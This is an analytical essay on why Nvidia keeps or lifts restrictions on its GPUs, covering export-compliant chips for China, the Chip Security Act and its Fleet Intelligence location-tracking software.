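Nvidia already had a technical barrier between gaming and data-centre cards, but deep learning had made it less effective. Computers commonly store a number in 64 bits (double precision), 32 (single) or 16 (half). Many scientific simulations need double precision, which games hardly use and GeForce cards handle slowly. Deep learning works well in half precision. TechRadar's *Here’s where Nvidia doesn’t want you to run its GeForce GPUs* pointed out that this made the cheap GeForce cards very efficient for deep learning, and described the licence change as a way to stop customers choosing them over Tesla cards.

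The double-precision limit was once artificial but is now built into the hardware. In 2013 Nvidia sold the same chip in two consumer cards, but the GTX Titan could run double precision at a third of its single-precision speed and the cheaper GTX 780 at only a twenty-fourth. Nvidia's recent gaming chips have just two double-precision circuits for every 128 single-precision ones, so the RTX 5090 runs double precision at a sixty-fourth of its single-precision speed, and no driver can change that. The low rate still protects some data-centre sales to scientists, but Nvidia would have good reason to leave out the extra circuits anyway, because they would make the chip bigger and gamers don't need them.

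A newer limit affects AI training. Nvidia's GPUs have circuits called tensor cores that multiply many pairs of numbers and add up the products, keeping the running total in 16 or 32 bits. Training normally uses 32 because rounding errors build up in a 16-bit total. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* reported that, according to Nvidia's published specifications, GeForce cards in these series run at half speed when they keep a 32-bit total. Professional cards from the same generations as the 20 and 30 series don't have this limit.

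In October 2026, outside developers released tools that remove this limit by changing settings in the GPU before the driver loads. WinFuture's *Schlechte Nachricht für Gamer* (2026) reported that an RTX 4090 went from 165.6 to 331.6 trillion operations per second, and that the cards' power draw did not change in tests. The benefit is smaller in everyday use. An unlocked RTX 3090 processed a chatbot user's input 14% to 36% faster but hardly sped up the answer, which depends mostly on memory speed. No working tool exists for the RTX 50 series. WinFuture expected companies to buy up used GeForce cards for AI data centres, even though the driver licence forbids using them there.

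### Sharing and connecting cards

In late November 2026 the developer Eric Hartford released Nvdriver, an experimental Linux driver intended to remove the limits in Nvidia's official driver. He had tested it on only one model of data-centre card, so it may not work on others. WinFuture's *Nachgebauter Nvidia-Treiber umgeht GPU-Sperren, steigert Performance* (2026), published on 2 December, lists the limits Nvdriver targets, which were still in place. They include the video-encoding cap and two limits that matter to businesses using AI or virtual desktops.

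One limit Nvidia has kept is the licence check for virtual GPUs, which let several virtual machines share a card. Nvidia earns money from this limit directly through software fees, and also by selling the more expensive cards that support sharing. Its general licence for enterprise software (NVIDIA, 2026) grants use for a set term, and only if the customer pays the fees.

The official driver also stops GeForce cards in one computer from exchanging data directly, so the data has to go through the computer's main memory instead. This hardly affects games, but an AI model too big for one card has to run on several cards that constantly exchange results. The limit therefore makes a group of GeForce cards a worse substitute for professional or data-centre GPUs.

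### CUDA programs on other companies' chips

CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing programs that run on its GPUs, and much AI and scientific software depends on it. A translation layer, such as the open-source project ZLUDA, lets existing CUDA programs run on other companies' chips. The CUDA licence forbids users to reverse-engineer the output of Nvidia's tools to translate it for a non-Nvidia platform.

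Tom's Hardware found this clause in the licence files installed with CUDA 11.6 and later versions, but not in those for 11.4 or 11.5. It thought the clause was probably aimed at ZLUDA, a project both Intel and AMD had taken part in, and at Chinese GPU makers. The clause is still in NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026), the licence for CUDA 13.3. It covers the output of Nvidia's tools, and developers keep the rights to their own applications under the licence, so rewriting a program's source code for an AMD chip doesn't appear to breach it.

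The CUDA clause limits what customers do with other companies' chips, so it is a usage restriction only in a loose sense. Nvidia's limit on the Titan Xp made that card less attractive, so competition from AMD was a reason to lift it. Stronger competition gives Nvidia more reason to keep the CUDA clause, because the clause makes AMD's chips less attractive. The clause helps protect Nvidia's data-centre sales, but nobody outside the company can tell how many of those sales depend on it, since customers also choose Nvidia for its chips and software.

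### Mining cards after mining

The dedicated mining cards are the closest comparison to the mining limiter, since the Merge ended the main purpose of both. Nvidia removed the limiter within a month but never lifted the limits on the mining cards.

The most powerful of them, the CMP 170HX, contains the same chip as the A100, Nvidia's top data-centre GPU at the time. In *All GB/s without FLOPS*, niconiconi measured how Nvidia had restricted it. Most scientific software relies on an instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step. The card ran this instruction at 0.39 trillion operations per second in single precision, a sixty-fourth of its hardware's theoretical speed. Ethereum mining uses whole-number arithmetic, which Nvidia left mostly unrestricted. Nvidia also limited the memory to 8GB and slowed the card's connection to the rest of the computer to less than 1GB per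 second.

These limits kept a very capable chip out of most other work. niconiconi changed two lines of a fluid-simulation program to avoid the slow instruction, and the program then ran more than three times as fast, at 90% of the A100's speed. After the Merge, used cards from mining farms sold in China for $400 to $500, about a tenth of their original price.

Outsiders began to remove the limits in 2026, when AI had made GPUs and memory scarce. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* described a free program that raised the usable memory from 8GB to 64GB. In November, a developer called Kate went further by attacking the chip's fuses. Ernicke's *Nvidia-Mining-GPU* reports that she soldered a small circuit board to the card and briefly lowered the chip's voltage until the fuse controller accepted changes that it should have blocked. The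 process could take from one to 48 hours. It permanently re-enabled memory and processor blocks, so limits set by fuses can sometimes be reversed.

All 80GB of memory worked on nine of the ten cards Kate examined. That suggests Nvidia had disabled a lot of working hardware, but Ernicke cautioned that some of the disabled parts might have been defective. The reduced arithmetic speed is harder to explain by defects, because Nvidia slowed one common instruction far more than the others. WinFuture's December list shows that the official driver was still limiting the cards' computing speed.

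Lifting these limits would bring Nvidia no obvious revenue, since it earns nothing from used-card sales. Nvidia could also lose sales if buyers chose unlocked mining cards over far more expensive ones. Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack* put the price of a CMP 170HX mining card at $2,500 and an A100 at $20,000.

### The limits side by side

Nvidia doesn't publish how much revenue each limit protects or costs, so those columns are judgements based on who each limit affects.

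| Limit | Revenue protected | Sales lost | Rival pressure | Evasion | Where enforced | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining limiter | Future GeForce sales; almost none after the Merge | Few | Unclear | Complete on most cards by May 2022 | Driver, tied to firmware and chip | Removed in 2022 |
| Video-encoding cap | Professional and data-centre cards for video | Some, among owners of one card | Intel and AMD | Easy with a patch | Driver | Raised from 2 to 12 |
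| Professional speed on the Titan Xp | Quadro cards | Some, to AMD | Strong | None known | Driver | Lifted in 2017 |
| Block on Adaptive-Sync monitors | G-Sync processors and customer loyalty | More as these monitors spread | Strong | Unclear | Driver | Lifted in 2019 |
| Laptop overclocking block | None obvious | Goodwill | Unclear | Older drivers | Driver | Lifted, then reimposed, in 2015 |
| Passthrough block | A few Quadro cards | Few | AMD, for years | Possible but awkward | Driver | Lifted in 2021 |
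| Data-centre ban | Data-centre and professional GPUs | Few | Unclear | Some breaches | Licence | Kept |
| Low double precision | Data-centre GPUs for science | Few | Unclear | None on recent chips | Chip design | Kept |
| Half-speed AI arithmetic | Professional and data-centre GPUs | Few | Unclear | Tools for RTX 20 to 40 | Settings in the GPU | Kept |
| No direct data exchange between GeForce cards | Professional and data-centre GPUs | Few | Unclear | Experimental driver | Driver | Kept |
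| Virtual GPU licensing | Software fees and dearer cards | Few | Unclear | Unofficial tool for some cards | Driver and licence | Kept |
| CUDA translation clause | Data-centre GPUs | Almost none | Strong, but a reason to keep it | Translation layers exist | Licence | Kept |
| Compute limits on mining cards | Data-centre GPUs | None on used cards | None | Tools since mid-2026 | Fuses, firmware and driver | Kept |

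The limits Nvidia kept mostly stop businesses from replacing expensive GPUs with cheap ones. Most of those it lifted protected less revenue or had begun to drive customers to AMD.

### When is a limit worth keeping?

A simple condition makes this comparison more precise. It is only an aid to reasoning, not a rule that Nvidia is known to follow. A vendor keeps a limit while

V + pF > L + M.

V is the revenue the limit protects, and L is the sales lost because of it. M is the cost of upkeep, such as updating a detector or answering complaints. p is the chance that the vendor is penalized for dropping the limit, and F is the size of that penalty. All the amounts should cover the same period, and profit is a better measure than revenue where the figures exist.

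Nobody penalises a company for dropping a limit it chose for itself, so pF is zero for a voluntary limit, and the vendor keeps the limit while V > L + M. The earlier calculation for the Titan was the same comparison without upkeep.

A vendor may keep a limit that has no commercial value if dropping it risks a fine. Suppose a limit protects no revenue, loses $3 million in sales and costs $1 million to maintain. The vendor would drop it, unless doing so carried a 10% chance of a $50 million fine. The expected fine would then be $5 million, which is more than the $4 million the limit costs. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reports that Nvidia began to require location checks of cloud companies outside the US, and the risk of a fine could affect whether it keeps them.

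The mining limiter fits the condition well, because its value to Nvidia nearly disappeared with the Merge and even a small maintenance cost then outweighed it. Nvidia's losses from the Adaptive-Sync block grew as more of these monitors reached the market. The data-centre ban is worth a lot to Nvidia and costs little to maintain. Its exception for blockchain fits the condition especially well, because Nvidia gained nothing by restricting those customers.

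For the encoding cap, the condition has to apply to each increase separately. Raising the cap from 5 sessions to 8 helped streamers with one card and lost Nvidia little revenue from businesses with several, while removing it would lose much more. The increase from 8 to 12 fits the condition less well, since hardly any GeForce owners seem to have needed it.

Nvidia's block on laptop overclocking doesn't fit the condition well. It protected no obvious sales, yet Nvidia introduced it, withdrew it after a backlash and brought it back about two months later. The condition fits if V includes the cost of repairing overheated laptops and L includes customers' anger, which faded. But if V and L can include anything, the condition has no explanatory value, because it would fit every possible outcome.

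The timing of the passthrough change is also hard to explain. Hobbyists had been getting around the block for years, so V had long been small, and L was close to zero in 2021 because Nvidia could sell every card it made. Upkeep might explain why Nvidia eventually lifted the block, but not why it waited until 2021.

The condition leaves out the cost of removing a limit, which matters for the mining cards. Nvidia would have had to write and test new software for cards it had almost stopped selling, so it might have left their limits in place even if V had been zero. Removing the mining limiter took little extra work because Nvidia was writing new GeForce drivers anyway. Inertia may therefore explain part of the difference between the two cases. For double precision, removing the limit would mean building a larger chip, so production costs alone could explain why it has lasted.

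### Broken, obsolete or only software?

Nvidia does not always give up on limits that people have broken, though it may have done so with passthrough. It repaired the mining limiter two weeks after NiceHash had fully unlocked most cards, and it has kept the encoding cap even though a patch to bypass it already existed in 2020. In 2026 a driver update also disabled an app that let RTX 50 owners raise their cards' power limit to 700 watts, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's latest driver update breaks mVolt+ overclocking functionality* reported, though Nvidia may not have intended this. The tools that unlock AI arithmetic and the mining cards are too new to show how Nvidia will respond.

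Evasion probably matters mainly by reducing V. A limit protects little revenue once most affected customers can get around it. Businesses are warier of patches, so evasion weakens limits on hobbyists faster than limits on businesses.

Nvidia lifted the mining limiter because it was obsolete, but the Titan Xp and Adaptive-Sync limits were still protecting more expensive products when Nvidia lifted them. The limits on Nvidia's mining cards did not become obsolete when the market for those cards collapsed, because their purpose was to keep the cards out of other kinds of computing, and AI made that purpose more valuable.

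Software enforcement makes a limit easier to lift on cards that Nvidia has already sold, but it is weak evidence that Nvidia will want to lift it. Nvidia lifted or loosened all six limits in the upper part of the table with new drivers. It could also lift at least four of the others just as easily, since the data-centre ban and the CUDA clause are only text, the official driver blocks direct data exchange between GeForce cards, and virtual GPU licensing relies on the driver and a licence. The mining limiter, moreover, relied on the card's firmware and the chip itself as well as the driver. For limits built into the chip, the better test is whether they return in the next generation, as low double precision has in each recent one.

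### Thirteen cases from one company

Thirteen limits are too few for statistical analysis, and they are not independent. All seven in the lower part of the table help protect Nvidia's data-centre or professional products. A simpler rule, that Nvidia keeps whatever protects its most profitable business, would describe most of the table about as well as the condition does. The Titan Xp is one of the few cases that fit the condition better than this rule, because Nvidia gave up some protection for its professional cards when AMD offered an alternative. But the evidence that AMD was the reason is mostly the timing.

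Nvidia has also left most of its motives unstated, and the reasons it did give, such as the one for the data-centre ban, suit its interests. The estimates of V and L come from outsiders who already know which limits survived and may therefore judge a limit valuable because it survived.

Press coverage has also shaped the list. Card owners noticed the end of the mining limiter because mining speed is easy to measure. If Nvidia quietly dropped a limit few people cared about, there may be no report of it. Other limits may still be undiscovered, and a limit Nvidia considered but never introduced would leave no trace. Limits that annoy hobbyists are probably overrepresented, because hobbyists test their cards and post the results, while a large company can negotiate with Nvidia in private.

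A fairer test would estimate V and L before Nvidia decides, which is still possible for the half-speed AI limit. Demand for AI hardware is strong, so V is probably high, and there is little sign that GeForce buyers are leaving because of the limit. The condition therefore predicts that Nvidia will keep the limit in the next GeForce generation. If Nvidia drops it while demand is still strong and rivals are taking few of these customers, the prediction will have failed, and the condition with it.

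## How has Nvidia responded to limits and tracking that governments want?

Nvidia chose all thirteen of those limits itself. Governments have wanted other limits, and Nvidia's response has depended largely on whether it could keep selling under them. When US export rules kept its best AI chips out of China, Nvidia quickly designed slower ones that met the rules. When US lawmakers proposed location checks on exported chips, it warned against backdoors and later offered customers an optional tracking tool. It announced that the tool would be compulsory for some customers only in November 2026.

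### Chips designed to fit the export rules

A US rule of October 2022 required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. It applied only to chips that reached two thresholds, one for computing power and one for the speed of exchanging data with other chips. The speed threshold was 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 reached exactly 600 and the newer H100 reached 900, so Nvidia could keep selling either chip to China without a licence if it lowered the chip's data exchange speed below 600.

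Nvidia lowered the speed at which its chips exchange data with each other. The A800 of late 2022 and the H800 of 2023 both exchanged data at 400 GB/s, a third less than the A100 and 56% less than the H100, but did AI arithmetic just as fast. The change had little effect on customers using one chip and a larger one on training large models across thousands of connected chips.

A year later the US dropped the connection threshold and judged chips by their computing power. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Confirms New US Controls Will Affect Some of Its Chips, Products* (2023) listed the A800 and H800 among the products that now needed a licence, along with the original chips and a gaming card, the RTX 4090.

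Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just under the new rule's limits. The rule scored each chip by multiplying its trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which restrictions began. Restrictions also applied to chips scoring 1,600 or more with at least 3.2 points per square millimetre of silicon, and the H20 had about 2.9. The H100 scores roughly 15,800, so the H20 has about 85% less computing power. But Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100, which helps a chatbot write its answers.

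In April 2025 the US required a licence for the H20 as well. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025), Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for H20 inventory and purchase commitments. The company had built the limit into the hardware, so when the threshold changed, it could not adjust the chips it had already made.

The US later loosened its policy. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much faster chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China* reported that the government would take a 25% fee and review exports case by case instead of refusing them by default. Newsday noted that the approval excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

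Nvidia can quickly build a limit that a government wants when it would otherwise lose a market. It met each rule while restricting its customers as little as the wording allowed, and the US twice had to write a new rule to cover the resulting products.

### A bill to locate chips

Export thresholds don't stop a smuggler from buying an unrestricted chip in another country and taking it to China. In *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill of that name, the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, were smuggled to China in 2024.

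Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would have the Commerce Department require a way to check that exported AI chips are still where they are allowed to be. That could mean on-site audits, certification by a US company that keeps control of the chips, or ping-based verification, which times a chip's replies to a server. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that Commerce would choose the method. The bill could therefore become law without any new tracking software.

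The time a chip takes to reply to a ping limits how far away it can be. Light travels 300 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies with a round trip of 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply that fast to a server in Singapore would show that the chip was not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. The owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner. To fake a closer location, someone would need to copy the chip's secret key and reply from a computer nearer the server.

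The Action Fund says pings can locate a chip to within about 50 miles, or 80 km. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a single server could place a chip within that distance only if the reply took no more than 0.8 milliseconds. That would require a nearby server and a very direct network route. It is much easier to show that a chip is in Singapore rather than China.

The bill became slower and weaker as it moved through Congress. Rehman, a blogger who has no legal training but quotes the bill at length, compared the original with the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026:

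| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce requires location checks | 180 days after the bill becomes law | One year |
| Companies must report failed checks and tampering | 180 days | One year |
| Commerce finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms | Obligatory if it finds them appropriate | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

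Rehman assumed that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), had lengthened the deadlines. The SIA did oppose the bill, and in March 2026 it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia is a member, but the statement came from the association, so it is only indirect evidence of what Nvidia wanted.

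### "No backdoors"

The bill also caused Nvidia trouble in China before Congress had voted on it. In July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 there again, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors (hidden ways into a system) in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips.

Nvidia responded in an August blog post that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). A kill switch would let somebody disable a chip remotely. Nvidia argued that such features would give hackers a way in, and that there was no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor.

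In the post, Nvidia reassured Chinese customers about the chips they were buying and warned American politicians not to ask for changes. But it mostly argued against things the Chip Security Act does not require, because a location check need not be secret or able to switch anything off. Nvidia also distinguished hardware backdoors from "software features, controlled by the user", in a passage that the Action Fund quotes with approval. The tracking tool Nvidia offered four months later was a software feature of this kind.

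### What Fleet Intelligence can and can't do

In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that data-centre operators could install to monitor their GPUs. Nvidia described it as "Opt-In" in the title of its blog post. Nvidia told Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling, Newsroom America reported. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025), Nvidia had already developed the location technology and demonstrated it in private.

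Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence, free to its data-centre customers. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) describes a small program that runs on the computer hosting the GPUs. The program sends Nvidia's cloud service measurements that include how busy each GPU is, its power use and temperature, and any memory errors. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence estimates location from data about the server and from communication delays, much as the bill's supporters propose.

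The service also performs attestation, a cryptographic check that a GPU is genuine and running approved firmware. In May this worked only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Operators could monitor older Hopper chips such as the H100, but without attestation they couldn't prove that the reports came from the hardware they claimed to own. A dishonest owner might therefore fake reports for GPUs that were no longer on site. The limitation seems to come from the service rather than the chips, since the Action Fund says working prototypes of location verification already exist on the H100.

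Control is divided between the operator and Nvidia. The operator installs the agent and can inspect its code, which Nvidia has published. Nvidia runs the cloud service that receives the data and the service that checks attestations. The agent only reads information and doesn't change the computer's settings. In a statement that Wccftech credited to Reuters, Nvidia said that nobody, including Nvidia, can disable its GPUs remotely.

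Fleet Intelligence therefore can't stop a smuggled chip from working. It also can't find one if the new owner never installs the agent, although a chip that suddenly stops reporting would give an auditor a reason to ask questions. None of the measurements that Converge Digest lists would identify who is renting a GPU. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, their location wouldn't reveal it, because the chips stay where they are supposed to be.

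Nvidia did not promote the service mainly as a way to fight smuggling. Lambda, a cloud company that tested it early, praised its warnings of hardware failures and its reports on the health of the fleet. Customers have reasons to install the service, and Nvidia has a reason to maintain it, even if no government asks where the GPUs are.

### The turn of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, MIT Technology Review interviewed Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the Chip Security Act. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could implement the bill's measures. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

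Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection alone is modest evidence. But it is easy to believe, because Nvidia had demonstrated location software by the end of 2025, and the Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based verification "technically feasible to develop". Foster's account matters mainly because it suggests that Nvidia's staff were more confident in private than its trade association was in public.

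The March version of the bill directs Commerce to require location checks using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" at the time the bill becomes law. So if Commerce accepted that ping-based checks were not yet feasible, it could rely on audits and certificates instead.

Nvidia has opposed mandatory controls built into its chips but has developed optional tracking software. In August 2025, it publicly rejected kill switches and backdoors, arguing that they would create security vulnerabilities. That December, it announced opt-in software that lets data center operators monitor their GPUs, including where they are located.

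On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. The tool would let them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia said Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Smugglers are estimated to have taken more chips than that to China in 2024 alone.

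The requirement applies only to foreign neoclouds. Nvidia did not say in its announcement when the requirement would start or what would happen to a company that refused. It may be difficult to enforce if a cloud company buys its chips from another seller. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire (2026) notes that Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers.

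### Huang's testimony and the state of the bill

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he regretfully believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged him over earlier statements that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion to China. Huang replied that he had not lied, because he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

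In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". This carefully limited claim would be true even if Nvidia had sold chips to smugglers it had failed to check properly. Huang offered Fleet Intelligence as a tool for detecting and preventing smuggling, but added that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that government and industry had to work together.

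Senator Mike Rounds asked why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, and Huang said that during inspections Megaspeed did not seem to want Nvidia to look at some of the boxes. Software that has GPUs regularly prove their identity and location might help, because inspectors would not have to guess what is in boxes they can't open. It would work only if someone had installed it and switched the machines on.

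McGuire said the events were a massive compliance failure at Nvidia and showed the risks of leaving enforcement to private companies. In his opening statement, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also asked whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

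On the day of the hearing, Scott also backed a group of chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The bills would go into the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach three of them. The Chip Security Act was one of three bills under consideration in November, so it is probably in the package. Congress had not passed it by 5 December.

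### Objections to tracking, and the replies

Nvidia's main public objection is that remote-control features would make its chips less secure. The Action Fund replies that location software would run separately from the customer's work and could not read data or turn a chip off. It also says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the clause it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

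Foster, who cosponsored the bill, said he intends to introduce another in 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate, which someone would verify before a chip could connect. Whoever issued the licences could disable a chip by refusing to renew its licence. Foster's plan therefore gives Nvidia's fear of kill switches some basis, but that fear is a poor argument against checking a chip's location.

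Customer trust is a harder problem for the bill's supporters. They point out that operators already record every GPU's power use and temperature, which might reveal when a company is training a model, and that a location accurate to 50 miles reveals much less. But foreign customers may care more about who receives the data than how much there is, and the location data is meant to help the US government. China's regulator reacted while the tracking was still only a proposal.

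The Action Fund adds that location data would stay with companies unless they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The March version of the bill appears to go further. It would require companies to tell Commerce whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time to fix the problem, so a long network failure might be enough to require a report. According to Rehman, the bill would also let Commerce keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip.

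Trade groups make the commercial objection most openly. The Information Technology Industry Council said that tracking could make American chip companies less competitive. The Action Fund answers that without location checks, the US must choose between tolerating smuggling and blocking sales to whole regions, and that blocked countries will look for Chinese suppliers. With checks, Nvidia could sell more to trusted buyers. This is a good argument for countries such as Malaysia, but it hardly applies to Nvidia's legal sales in China, where buyers may not want an American tracking system on any terms.

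The bill's supporters also suspect that chipmakers don't want to lose the income from smuggled chips. They quote David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" because "it's profitable". The estimated $5 billion to $7 billion would be about 4% to 5% of Nvidia's $130.5 billion revenue in the fiscal year that roughly matches 2024. Nvidia would probably have lost less than that from effective tracking. Part of the estimate may be smugglers' profit, and while AI chips were scarce, other customers would have bought many of the same GPUs, just as gamers bought the cards that miners passed up in 2021.

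The trade groups want location verification proven "at a global deployment scale" before the law requires it. The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, since the same groups oppose the deployment that would provide the proof. Nvidia has weakened its allies' position by running a similar system, Fleet Intelligence, on over 100,000 GPUs and planning to make it compulsory abroad. The SIA's doubts still have some basis, because customers who volunteered to install Fleet Intelligence had no reason to deceive it. Their experience is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work against smugglers.

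The groups also object that many data centres have no outside network connection and couldn't answer pings. The bill's other options, such as audits, address this but would mean returning to inspections like those at Megaspeed.

### A change of policy or a concession?

Eastland and King reported for Bloomberg that Nvidia's announcement was a shift from its past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026). That reading is reasonable, since Nvidia had offered location tracking as an option for a year and is now imposing it on customers. It also created the post of chief compliance officer and supported a law to give the government's new rules on remote access to chips a firmer legal basis. Huang told the Senate that until recently he had not understood Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough.

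The timing suggests that Nvidia's announcement was a concession. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia made the announcement on a Monday, Huang had a closed-door interview with House members on Tuesday, and the Senate hearing followed on Thursday. Congress was settling the contents of the defence act in the same weeks. A company hoping to avoid a strict tracking law would want to show that it was already solving the problem, with a tool it had designed and could revise. The law Nvidia endorsed concerned remote access, not the location checks in the Chip Security Act.

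If Nvidia was trying to head off the bill, it had not succeeded by 3 December, when Scott gave his support. But Nvidia might still influence how Commerce carries out the law. Commerce would choose among the permitted methods, and Fleet Intelligence would be an obvious candidate because it is already in use. Nvidia could then comply using software it would have maintained anyway.

Nvidia also had a commercial reason to require tracking, one compatible with either reading. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced that exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Until then, a cloud company in Malaysia could often buy GPUs without proving where they would stay. Now it has to convince an American official, and location records might help.

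Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, spoke to Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia reseller with its Asia-Pacific base in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that the licence rule would slow down business with honest customers, but he was happy to adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it would help his customers get approval. A reseller in his position may have to accept tracking to make a sale, as Nvidia had to accept a slower connection to sell the A800. Nvidia hasn't said whether this influenced its decision, and the US government had not promised to approve licences more readily for buyers who use the tool.

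## What does this record predict about governance features that cost revenue?

Nvidia has commercial reasons to maintain Fleet Intelligence, but many other governance features would offer its customers little. Nvidia's record supports the prediction that if it voluntarily adopted one of these features and the feature reduced sales, it would eventually drop it, weaken it or stop maintaining it.

### Why a voluntary feature might not last

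The prediction follows from the condition for keeping a limit, V + pF > L + M. A location check mainly helps governments enforce export rules, so V, the revenue it protects for Nvidia, is small. L, the sales it loses, could be large. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia while tracking was still a proposal, and customers who dislike a check can look for another supplier. M, the upkeep, is probably higher than for the encoding cap, because smugglers will keep trying to fake a chip's location as long as smuggling is profitable. For a voluntary feature, pF is zero, so the condition fails.

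Nvidia could also act alone. Its current GPUs accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and few owners would object to a version with a weaker check. Nvidia would probably avoid abolishing the feature openly, since that would anger the government that wanted it. It has less conspicuous options, all of which have precedents:

- Nvidia could relax the feature in an update without announcing it, as it did when it removed the mining limiter. Suppose a server in Singapore accepts replies that take up to 10 milliseconds, which puts a chip within 1,500 km. Accepting 20 milliseconds would extend the limit to 3,000 km, and a chip in Hainan could pass.
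- It could exempt some customers, as its ban on GeForce cards in data centres once exempted blockchain processing.
- It could leave the feature off unless customers chose to install it, which was how it first offered Fleet Intelligence.
- It could leave a known bypass unrepaired, as it seems to have done with the patch for the encoding cap.

Outsiders might not notice if Nvidia weakened a governance feature such as a location check. Miners had a reason to measure their cards' speed, but an honest owner would see no difference if a location check became easier to pass, and a smuggler would have no reason to report it.

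### How similar are the limits Nvidia lifted?

The mining limiter is the best-known precedent, but it is weak evidence about features that cost revenue because it lost Nvidia few sales. Some miners bought limited cards anyway. Digital Money Box's *Nvidia’s Lite Hash Rate Tech to Stop Crypto Miners ‘Was Pointless’* repeated an interview with Teeter, a Colorado miner making $4,500 a month, who had bought limited cards and said the limiter wasn't a "deal-breaker". This is only one miner's account, but it is consistent with the rise in Nvidia's gaming revenue that year.

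The limiter's removal also did no obvious harm to anyone, because Ethereum mining had ended. A government would still need location checks after they became inconvenient for Nvidia, and it would probably protest if Nvidia removed them. Still, the limiter's removal shows that Nvidia can lift a restriction from millions of cards without warning, and that it will do so once it gains nothing from the restriction, even if keeping it would cost little.

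The encoding cap is a closer comparison. It annoyed customers who could buy from Intel or AMD instead, and Nvidia relaxed it in steps. But Nvidia had introduced the cap for its own benefit, and nobody outside the company relied on it. Nvidia also kept the part that protected its more expensive cards, the single limit shared by all the GeForce cards in a computer. A location check may have no part that earns money, so Nvidia would have less reason to stop weakening it.

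Competition could add to the pressure, as it probably did with the Titan Xp and Adaptive-Sync monitors. If AMD sold an equally good AI chip with no location check, Nvidia would have a stronger reason to drop its own.

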